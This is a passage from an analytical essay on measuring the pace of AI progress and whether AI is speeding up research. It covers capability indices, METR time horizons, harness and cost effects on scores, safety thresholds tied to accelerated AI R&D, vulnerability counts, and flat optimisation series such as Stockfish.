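where F is the training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. It estimates k from families of models that Meta trained with the same methods at different sizes, then calculates b for the other models. On its own scale, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that would have remained if training compute had stayed constant. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between families, and the gain at constant compute could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5 units. A range this wide could hide a doubling in the rate of software progress. Grace's chess estimate had a similar weakness.

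A model's score also depends on how much is spent running it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 43 on its own index with the lowest effort setting and at 57 with the highest. The cost per task rises from $1.42 to $6.24 and the time from 3.6 to 22.2 minutes, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Rosetta Stone paper kept the best score when a model had been tested at several settings, so a developer can raise the record by adding a more expensive setting. In Epoch's current table, GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation on each answer, scores 3 points higher than GPT-5.5, released on the same day. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about two and a half months of progress.

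Scores can also hide an improvement in speed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. A chart of the percentages would not show that the newer model takes about half the time.

### One model, two scores on one day

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools and memory. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that the model scored 62.7% with its standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. OpenAI's launch announcement,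 *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9%.

In July, the foundation had scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, so the gain from July to September is 32.5 points on the standard harness. Using the 99.9% score instead would give a gain of 69.7 points, more than half of it from the change of harness. The 99.9% is a real result, and users who have those memory features may benefit. But the standard harness is much better for measuring the rate of progress, provided that the foundation doesn't change it.

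### New tasks and a corrected calculation

METR has changed its tasks and its calculations. Version 1.1 of its time-horizon estimates, published in January 2026, uses a new task suite. METR also applied this suite to older models, back to GPT-4, which has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. The original 2025 study found that the doubling time fell from about seven months to four in 2024. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days. That figure reflects newer models as well as new tasks, so an analyst has to compare the same models on both suites to measure the effect of the tasks.

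In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical modelling, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A cut that falls mainly on recent models also lowers the measured growth rate. On the January figures, the horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes in the 273 days between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, so it doubled every 113 days. If the correction took the full 20% off the newer model and nothing off the older one, the doubling time would rise to 130 days, and progress would appear 13% slower without any change in either model.

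The suite is also running out of hard tasks. In May 2026, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". Until METR adds longer tasks, its series can't show whether progress sped up or slowed after that.

Epoch's scores change too, because every new result can alter the estimates for old models. GPT-5.6 Sol has 161.1 points in a table that Epoch compiled in the summer of 2026 and 162 in Epoch's mid-September reading. The difference is small, but a chart extended one new score at a time will contain many like it. Downloading the whole series again is safer.

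### Four metrics and eight curves

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. It fitted eight curves to each. One was a straight line, and another was a line with at most one bend. A third used separate lines for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and for all other models. The other five curved upward, from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

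Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error over the next six months. It then added one more model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. Under this test, a flexible curve does not do better by fitting the noise in old scores.

Three of the metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, and WeirdML V2 showed none. For those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump in level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smooth upward curves predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear from the study whether the rate changed once or is still rising.

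The three metrics are not independent. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which are also part of the ECI. Epoch notes that all three metrics concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can therefore train models on such tasks by trial and error, and other skills may not have improved as quickly.

### Why WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration

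WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without external tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. If so, models have improved faster at working with tools and many attempts than at getting code right in a few attempts without tools.

Other benchmarks may let newer models use more attempts or better tools than older ones had, which could account for part of the acceleration they show. WeirdML V2 is closer to a fixed-condition series because every model gets the same five attempts, although training compute still varies. One test would be to rerun the same old and new models on WeirdML V2 with 50 attempts and a set of tools. If the slope then bent upward, the restrictions would explain the difference between WeirdML V2 and the other benchmarks.

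Epoch's other explanation is that the data can't reveal a break, because they include only about one year of models from before reasoning models appeared. Suppose six record-setting models were spread over that year, and each added a random deviation of 2 points that its successors kept. The early slope would then have a standard error of 2 × √5, or about 4.5 points a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the rate on the ECI rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. That rise would be only 1.6 standard errors, even if the later slope were known exactly.

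The validation method also favours a straight line when data are scarce, because curves with more parameters predict badly when fitted to few points. The earliest fit for WeirdML V2 used data up to January 2025, four months after the first reasoning models came out, so it included hardly any of them. This lack of statistical power is probably enough to explain the result. The restricted setting may also contribute, but nobody has shown that it does.

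### The break of April 2024

The Rosetta Stone paper tested its method for detecting acceleration on simulated data. It generated models whose capability suddenly began to grow two, four or eight times as fast, and benchmarks that got harder at a constant rate. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. The method estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone, then looked for the best place to put a bend in a line fitted to those estimates. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

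On data without any acceleration, the method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. At the average rate, an alarm would raise a 25% chance that the rate of progress has doubled to only 47%, even if the method caught every real doubling. The paper recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

The best-fitting bend in the real scores was in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the twofold increase that the paper required for an alarm. Epoch's earlier analysis dated the acceleration of METR's horizon to October 2024 and put it at 40%. The bend in the ECI came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, although reasoning models are the usual explanation for both accelerations.

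More recent scores from Epoch AI suggest that progress also sped up among non-reasoning models. The best non-reasoning score rose about 3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then about 11 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. This is weak evidence, because the date of the change was chosen by looking at the scores and the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130. If the speedup is real, reasoning can't be the whole cause. Epoch says several changes came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of trial-and-error training and more computation per answer.

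### Readings up to September 2026

Epoch AI now estimates that frontier models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. In December 2025, Epoch's *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. The lower figure isn't evidence of a slowdown, because it falls within the earlier interval and covers a period that starts later.

The index shows no clear change in pace at January 2026, the breakpoint METR suggested for other kinds of discovery. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by 15.0 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which fits the same pace.

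These numbers are less certain than they look. Epoch's 90% intervals are 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 153.0 to 157.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The estimated change in the rate is 0.2 points a year, with a 95% margin of about 11 if the errors in the three scores are independent, so the rate could have fallen to about 4 points a year or risen to 26. Fitting lines through every record would narrow the margin somewhat, but half a year is a short period for testing a slope.

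A general index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. A general index with more mathematics benchmarks would show faster recent progress.

### Safety thresholds set as multiples of the usual rate

Some AI companies have promised stronger protections if AI speeds up AI development beyond a certain point. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the wording:

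| Company | Rate that crosses the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline, plausibly because of automated research | Rate expected without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI | Five times the baseline, for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates |

They propose a minimum that all three could accept, which is progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. If Anthropic's doubling has to last a year, it produces 12 extra months of progress. Three months at five times the usual rate also produce 12, because each month adds four extra months of progress.

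Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed baseline period, because a baseline that keeps moving absorbs the acceleration it should reveal. Suppose the rate starts at 10 points a year in 2024 and grows by half every year:

| Year | Points per year | Multiple of the previous year | Multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | | 1 |
| 2025 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2026 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 2027 | 33.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
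| 2028 | 50.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

The rate never reaches twice the previous year's, but it passes twice the 2024 rate in 2026 and five times it in 2028.

Companies also have to choose the baseline period carefully, because the same progress could cross the threshold with one baseline and stay far below it with another. With Epoch's rates from before and after April 2024, a company that gained 40 points a year would be improving at five times the earlier rate but only 2.7 times the later one.

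Anterola and colleagues apply their rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 points on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, calculated from a different set of benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 points 134 days earlier, so the rate was 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, which is above two but well below five. However, 134 days at that rate amount to only about seven extra months of progress, and Anthropic's doubling sustained for a year would require twelve.

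The ratio depends heavily on whose version of the index is used. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's version rose by 7 points, or 35 points a year, while Epoch's rose by 5 points, or 25 points a year. On Epoch's scores, Claude Fable 5 improved on Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.4 times the same baseline rate.

Over three months, a small change in test conditions makes a large difference to the measured rate of progress. If a company tested its newest model with a more expensive setting that added 3 points, the measured rate would rise by 12 points a year, nearly three-quarters of the baseline rate, even if its research had not sped up. A company that wants to use such a threshold should keep the harness and the running cost the same for both models.

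Crossing the threshold still wouldn't show that AI had caused the acceleration, since the company might have used much more training compute. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether compute also broke from its trend, if companies share the data. They add that faster progress may call for stronger protections whatever its cause. A company could isolate software progress by training a small model every quarter with its latest methods and a constant compute budget. This would produce a fixed-condition series much like a speedrun, but based on the methods behind its frontier models.

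## What a flat series says about AI's effect on research

If AI has sped up research, public records of discovery should show it. In its August 2026 note, METR looked at three fields and took January 2026 as the date when AI's effects might have become visible. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. Mathematics probably sped up, though METR found this hard to measure. Seven series on optimisation, which come closest to fixed conditions, showed no clear change.

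Because AI agents did all the data collection and analysis, METR expects some mistakes to remain despite its audit, and the gain for Gurobi 13 is one of them. METR counted only public discoveries, so any that AI companies keep private are missing.

### The rise in reported vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and each published one normally gets a CVE number. METR counted these numbers for several projects, including curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts it. The yearly rates assume that the pace up to each cut-off date continues:

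| Project | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026, up to | Yearly rate in 2026 | Multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 66 | 11 |
| curl | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 75 | 8 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 578 | 2.8 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 3,150 | 2.5 |

Curl's pace held later in the year. Half of its 36 came with a single release in June, so its yearly rate could have been a fluke of the cut-off date, but the security company AISLE (2026) says that the October release fixed another 24 and the one before it at least six. That makes 66 or more by mid-October, or 84 a year.

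Attackers are using few of these flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counted 45% more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) put the year's total at about 95,000 CVEs by November, with about 200 on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Exploitation can lag discovery by months or years, so the gap may narrow. The gap may also mean that many of the new finds are minor. In curl, 12 of the 15 finds that METR marked as AI-related had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21.

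None of these counts was made under fixed conditions. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that an Anthropic service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, partly because they have been raising the threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. Curl's count could therefore fall next year even if people find just as many flaws.

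However, the rise up to June is too large to be explained by definitions, and a higher volume of reports doesn't fully explain it either. Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes Stenberg's estimate that reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. Confirmed vulnerabilities grew about eightfold, so a much larger share of the reports must have been correct. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, dates the surge in good reports to around March, soon after METR's breakpoint.

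### More mathematics, with a weak baseline

Mathematicians are posting more papers. Submissions in combinatorics to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. But submission counts are a poor measure of discovery, and the growth is uneven across fields. In June, Brand found that arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, while other categories had sped up only a little on average.

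Old lists of unsolved problems are a better measure, because nobody can add easy ones to them. Ben Green, a mathematician, has circulated a list of 100 since 2018, and people solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, or 1.9 a year. Between Green's December 2025 revision and mid-August, METR counts two more problems as solved and a third as half solved. AI contributed to one of the two full solutions and to the half solution. Even if the third problem counts as fully solved, the old rate would give about an 11% chance of three or more solutions in that period.

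The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows a clearer jump in solutions in 2026, many of them credited to AI. It also shows a jump in 2024 that METR can't explain. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper cited for it, and the list's maintainer warns against using his records to measure speed.

### Series too sparse to bend

Three of the seven optimisation series change so rarely that their flatness is almost no evidence about AI's effect on research. One is the Hutter Prize, which rewards better compression of a fixed one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia, within limits on processor time and memory. Nobody has set a new record since October 2023. By January 2026 the record had already stood for more than two years, so seven more months without a new one look no different from the months before.

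The matrix-multiplication exponent, ω, describes how the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows with n. The method taught in school takes about n³ operations, and mathematicians try to prove that a smaller power is enough. They lowered the power from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only another 0.0024. Those six came over 14 years, or one every 2.3 years. At that rate, the chance of seeing none between January and mid-August 2026 is 77%. The chance would still be 59% if AI had doubled the rate, and it would be 27% if AI had multiplied the rate by five.

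Waiting for a new record is of limited help. At the doubled rate, it would take almost two years to have an 80% chance of one. A record in that time is also more likely than not at the old rate, so seeing one would be only weak evidence that the rate had doubled.

The third sparse series follows the MIPLIB problems that no solver has fully solved. The maintainers have published 28 batches of improved solutions, the largest in late 2019 and early 2020. Each batch is dated by its release, but the solutions in it may be much older. The remaining problems also get harder on average as people solve the easier ones, so a steady rate of new solutions could hide faster progress.

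The claim that optimisation hasn't accelerated depends mostly on two of the other four series, Stockfish and nanoGPT, because Gurobi had no release in 2026 until November and the CIFAR-10 speedrun has only a few records. Neither Stockfish nor nanoGPT is certainly flat. METR calls the nanoGPT evidence unclear, and Pohl's ratings are weak evidence that Stockfish's rate rose.

### Money, suitable tasks, secrecy and data

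One of METR's four possible reasons for the contrast between fields is that people have spent far more on AI for finding vulnerabilities. In April, Anthropic announced up to $100 million in credits for that work. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, describes how an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI. METR mentions no comparable programme for chess engines or solvers.

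Low spending may itself result from low returns, though. METR gave its best agent up to $10,000 to improve the nanoGPT record, and the gain was about 1.5%. METR estimates that a person would need about 24 hours to achieve that, so the agent cost up to about $400 per hour of human work it replaced, which is more than most hobbyists would pay.

The tasks may also suit AI less. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. If λ is the share of improvements within the agent's reach, the share still undiscovered is

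λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

where x_H is the money spent on people and x_A the money spent on agents. The constants r_H and r_A set how fast each kind of spending turns up improvements. Agent effort appears only in the first term, so no amount of it touches the upper branches.

Suppose that people alone find a fifth of the remaining improvements each year, and that a new agent can reach only a fifth of them. The agent finds its fifth within weeks, making a year's worth of human progress. People then go on finding a fifth of what is left each year. The series jumps once and returns to its old slope, so someone who looks only for changes in slope would report no acceleration. In practice, as Cunningham and Shetty point out, many small jumps from frequent releases of better agents could merge into a steeper line.

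The model fits the evidence fairly well. Every shallow flaw found in curl adds one to the count, while a chess patch has to improve an engine that people have tuned for more than a decade. Gains also depend on the starting point. An agent that Andrej Karpathy ran for two days on his own training code tried about 700 changes, kept about 20 and made the code 11% faster. METR's agents gained far less on nanoGPT, where dozens of contributors had already worked on the code. But the model doesn't resolve METR's main puzzle. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost, yet no general rise in records followed.

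Secrecy could explain part of the nanoGPT result. Google DeepMind says its AlphaEvolve agent made one important routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AI companies may have many similar gains that they never announce. Anthropic also limits the help that Claude Fable 5 gives with developing frontier models, which could hold back outsiders. But secrecy doesn't explain why the chess and Gurobi series look flat, because volunteers have every reason to submit better chess patches and Gurobi advertises its speedups.

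Poor data can't explain the difference between fields, because the vulnerability counts are worse than the chess data and still show the rise. An eightfold rise is visible in almost any data, but a 50% rise could be present in all seven optimisation series without anyone noticing.

### Twice the effort for the same slope

METR's list leaves out another possibility, which is that research gets harder as a field matures. More effort may then be necessary just to keep the old pace. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, measured this for Stockfish with a formula from growth economics:

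g = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here g is the growth rate of the engine's efficiency A, and I is the research effort. The exponent β sets how quickly progress gets harder as efficiency rises, and θ is a constant. λ sets how much extra effort helps at any moment, unlike in the apple model, where λ is the agent's reach.

They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which Stockfish's developers try out patches. They measured efficiency by Elo gains, counting 99 Elo as one doubling. Their best estimates from 255 data points were β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08.

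Doubling the tests multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.392, or 1.31. An engine that is 82 Elo stronger is 1.77 times as efficient, and this multiplies the rate by 1.77^(−0.476), or 0.76. The two effects cancel:

| | At the start | 82 Elo later, same number of tests | 82 Elo later, twice the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of difficulty | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Effect of tests | 1 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Elo gained per year | 50 | 38 | 50 |

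At 50 Elo a year, the engine takes about 20 months to gain 82 Elo, so the developers have to double their testing that often to maintain that rate. If AI supplied all of the extra effort, it would be responsible for about a quarter of the final rate, and the chart would show no acceleration.

A sudden doubling of testing would also be hard to detect. The rate would jump by 16 Elo a year, from 50 to 66, and drift back to 50 within about 17 months. In the earlier example with random steps, a change had to be at least 34 Elo a year to be reliably detected from a year of scores. An eightfold rise in testing would lift the rate to about 113 Elo a year, which would probably be detectable from half a year of scores. A flat Stockfish series is therefore decent evidence against a very large rise in effective research effort, but almost no evidence against a doubling.

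The estimates also suggest why Stockfish might have slowed after 2022. Fishtest's volume grew by 23% a year over the period studied, and under the formula, that growth produces only about 24 Elo a year in the long run. Pohl's ratings show a similar gain of about 25 Elo a year between versions 16 and 18, although his scale is different.

One weakness of the study is that more people may run tests when progress looks promising, which would make the number of tests partly a result of progress. Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this and warn that further controls could overturn their finding. A count of tests also misses the quality of the ideas. If AI proposed better patches, Stockfish would improve faster with the same number of tests. METR's comparison doesn't include test counts for 2026, but Fishtest publishes them, and they would show whether the flat slope took more effort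 than before.

### From a steeper slope to its cause

The opposite mistake is to credit AI with every acceleration. Fixed conditions hold the machine, the tasks and the opponent constant, but not the people, money and computing power behind the research. The hours one enthusiast put in could explain the faster nanoGPT records of late 2025. An Alignment Forum commenter, matheus popst, argues that the acceleration in Epoch's index came at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers much, and suggests that companies were scaling up expensive new methods from a low base. This is one person's argument, but the timing makes it hard to attribute that acceleration to automated research.

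Even for curl, AI isn't the only possible explanation for the rise. In May, Stenberg blogged that Anthropic's Mythos model had found a vulnerability in curl, and AISLE (2026) says that his post "unleashed a wave of research". Excluding the finds marked as AI-related, curl's 2026 rate is still about 5 times its 2025 rate, and OpenSSL's is more than 3 times. Either many people used AI without saying so, or many more people were looking for vulnerabilities.

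Stenberg mainly credits better tools. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he says that the platform curl uses for reports had changed nothing that could explain the shift, and that many other projects have seen it too. This rules out causes specific to curl, but not a general surge of interest in security.

A credit to AI also doesn't prove that a discovery depended on it. Hackaday quotes OpenSSH's developers as saying they have seen several bugs found with AI and then found independently by someone else. Subtracting every find credited to AI would therefore overstate AI's contribution, while relying on the credits would miss AI use that went uncredited.

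Random assignment gives the cleanest evidence. In METR's 2025 trial, which Willison summarises, 16 experienced programmers worked on tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of AI today. The gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) adds that reported speed gains probably overstate the value of the work, because people also use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before.

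Inside AI companies, records of staff and computing would help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the number of researchers, the way computing power is divided between activities, and the share of spending that goes on computing. They would compare these with the yearly fall in the computing needed for a given level of performance. In the simplest cases, the causes leave different traces:

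| Cause of faster progress | Number of researchers | Computing for experiments | Computing to run AI on research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| More experiments | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| Automated research | Little change or a fall | Little change | Rises |

At a real company, all three columns will probably rise together. The company could separate them by giving a new AI system to randomly chosen teams a few months before the others and comparing the teams' progress.

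Testers could also run the search for vulnerabilities under fixed conditions. They would give each new AI model the same budget to search the same version of curl, and maintainers would judge the reported vulnerabilities by one standard without knowing which model found them. A rise in confirmed vulnerabilities would then come from better AI, not from changes in public attention or in what counts as a vulnerability.

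### Chess engines as a stand-in for frontier AI research

People who treat the flat series as evidence can argue that AI has nearly ideal conditions in these fields. A computer scores every attempt, and experiments are cheap. For Stockfish and the speedruns, the code is also public. Feedback in frontier training is slower and more expensive, and Cunningham and Shetty expect the work to be harder for agents for that reason. If AI can't make an engine improve noticeably faster, a severalfold speedup of research on frontier models seems unlikely.

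The returns measured for Stockfish suggest the same thing. The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, was about 0.83. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why a value of 1 matters. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling their efficiency would double the research effort. With returns above 1, this would more than double efficiency again, and progress would keep accelerating. With returns below 1, each round would bring a smaller proportional gain than the last. The standard error is 0.15, so the Stockfish estimate doesn't exclude a value above 1. Epoch's median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming are all above 1, but each comes from a single growth rate.

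The best counterargument is that frontier models improve in ways these series can't measure. According to Epoch AI, much of their progress probably comes from better training data and from a few inventions that help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. The nanoGPT contest fixes both the training text and the size of the machine, so it would miss most gains of either kind. Stockfish is also an old program that has been tuned for years, whereas AI companies keep finding new methods with plenty of easy improvements left.

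This argument is strong enough that a flat chess series doesn't rule out METR's estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic. But it also weakens the case for runaway progress. If many gains appear only when companies train larger models, AI researchers can't produce those gains by thinking alone, and the supply of computing power limits how fast they can make progress. The Epoch analysis leans towards that view but describes the evidence as weak.

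An AI company could test directly how well chess engine development stands in for its own research. It could give the agents that work on its models a month and a generous testing budget to improve Stockfish, then publish the gain measured against a frozen opponent. If the agents added 50 Elo, a year's normal progress, the flat public series would mostly reflect how little anyone had tried to improve Stockfish with such agents. If they added only 2 Elo, their success inside the company would have to depend on something that chess engine development lacks.
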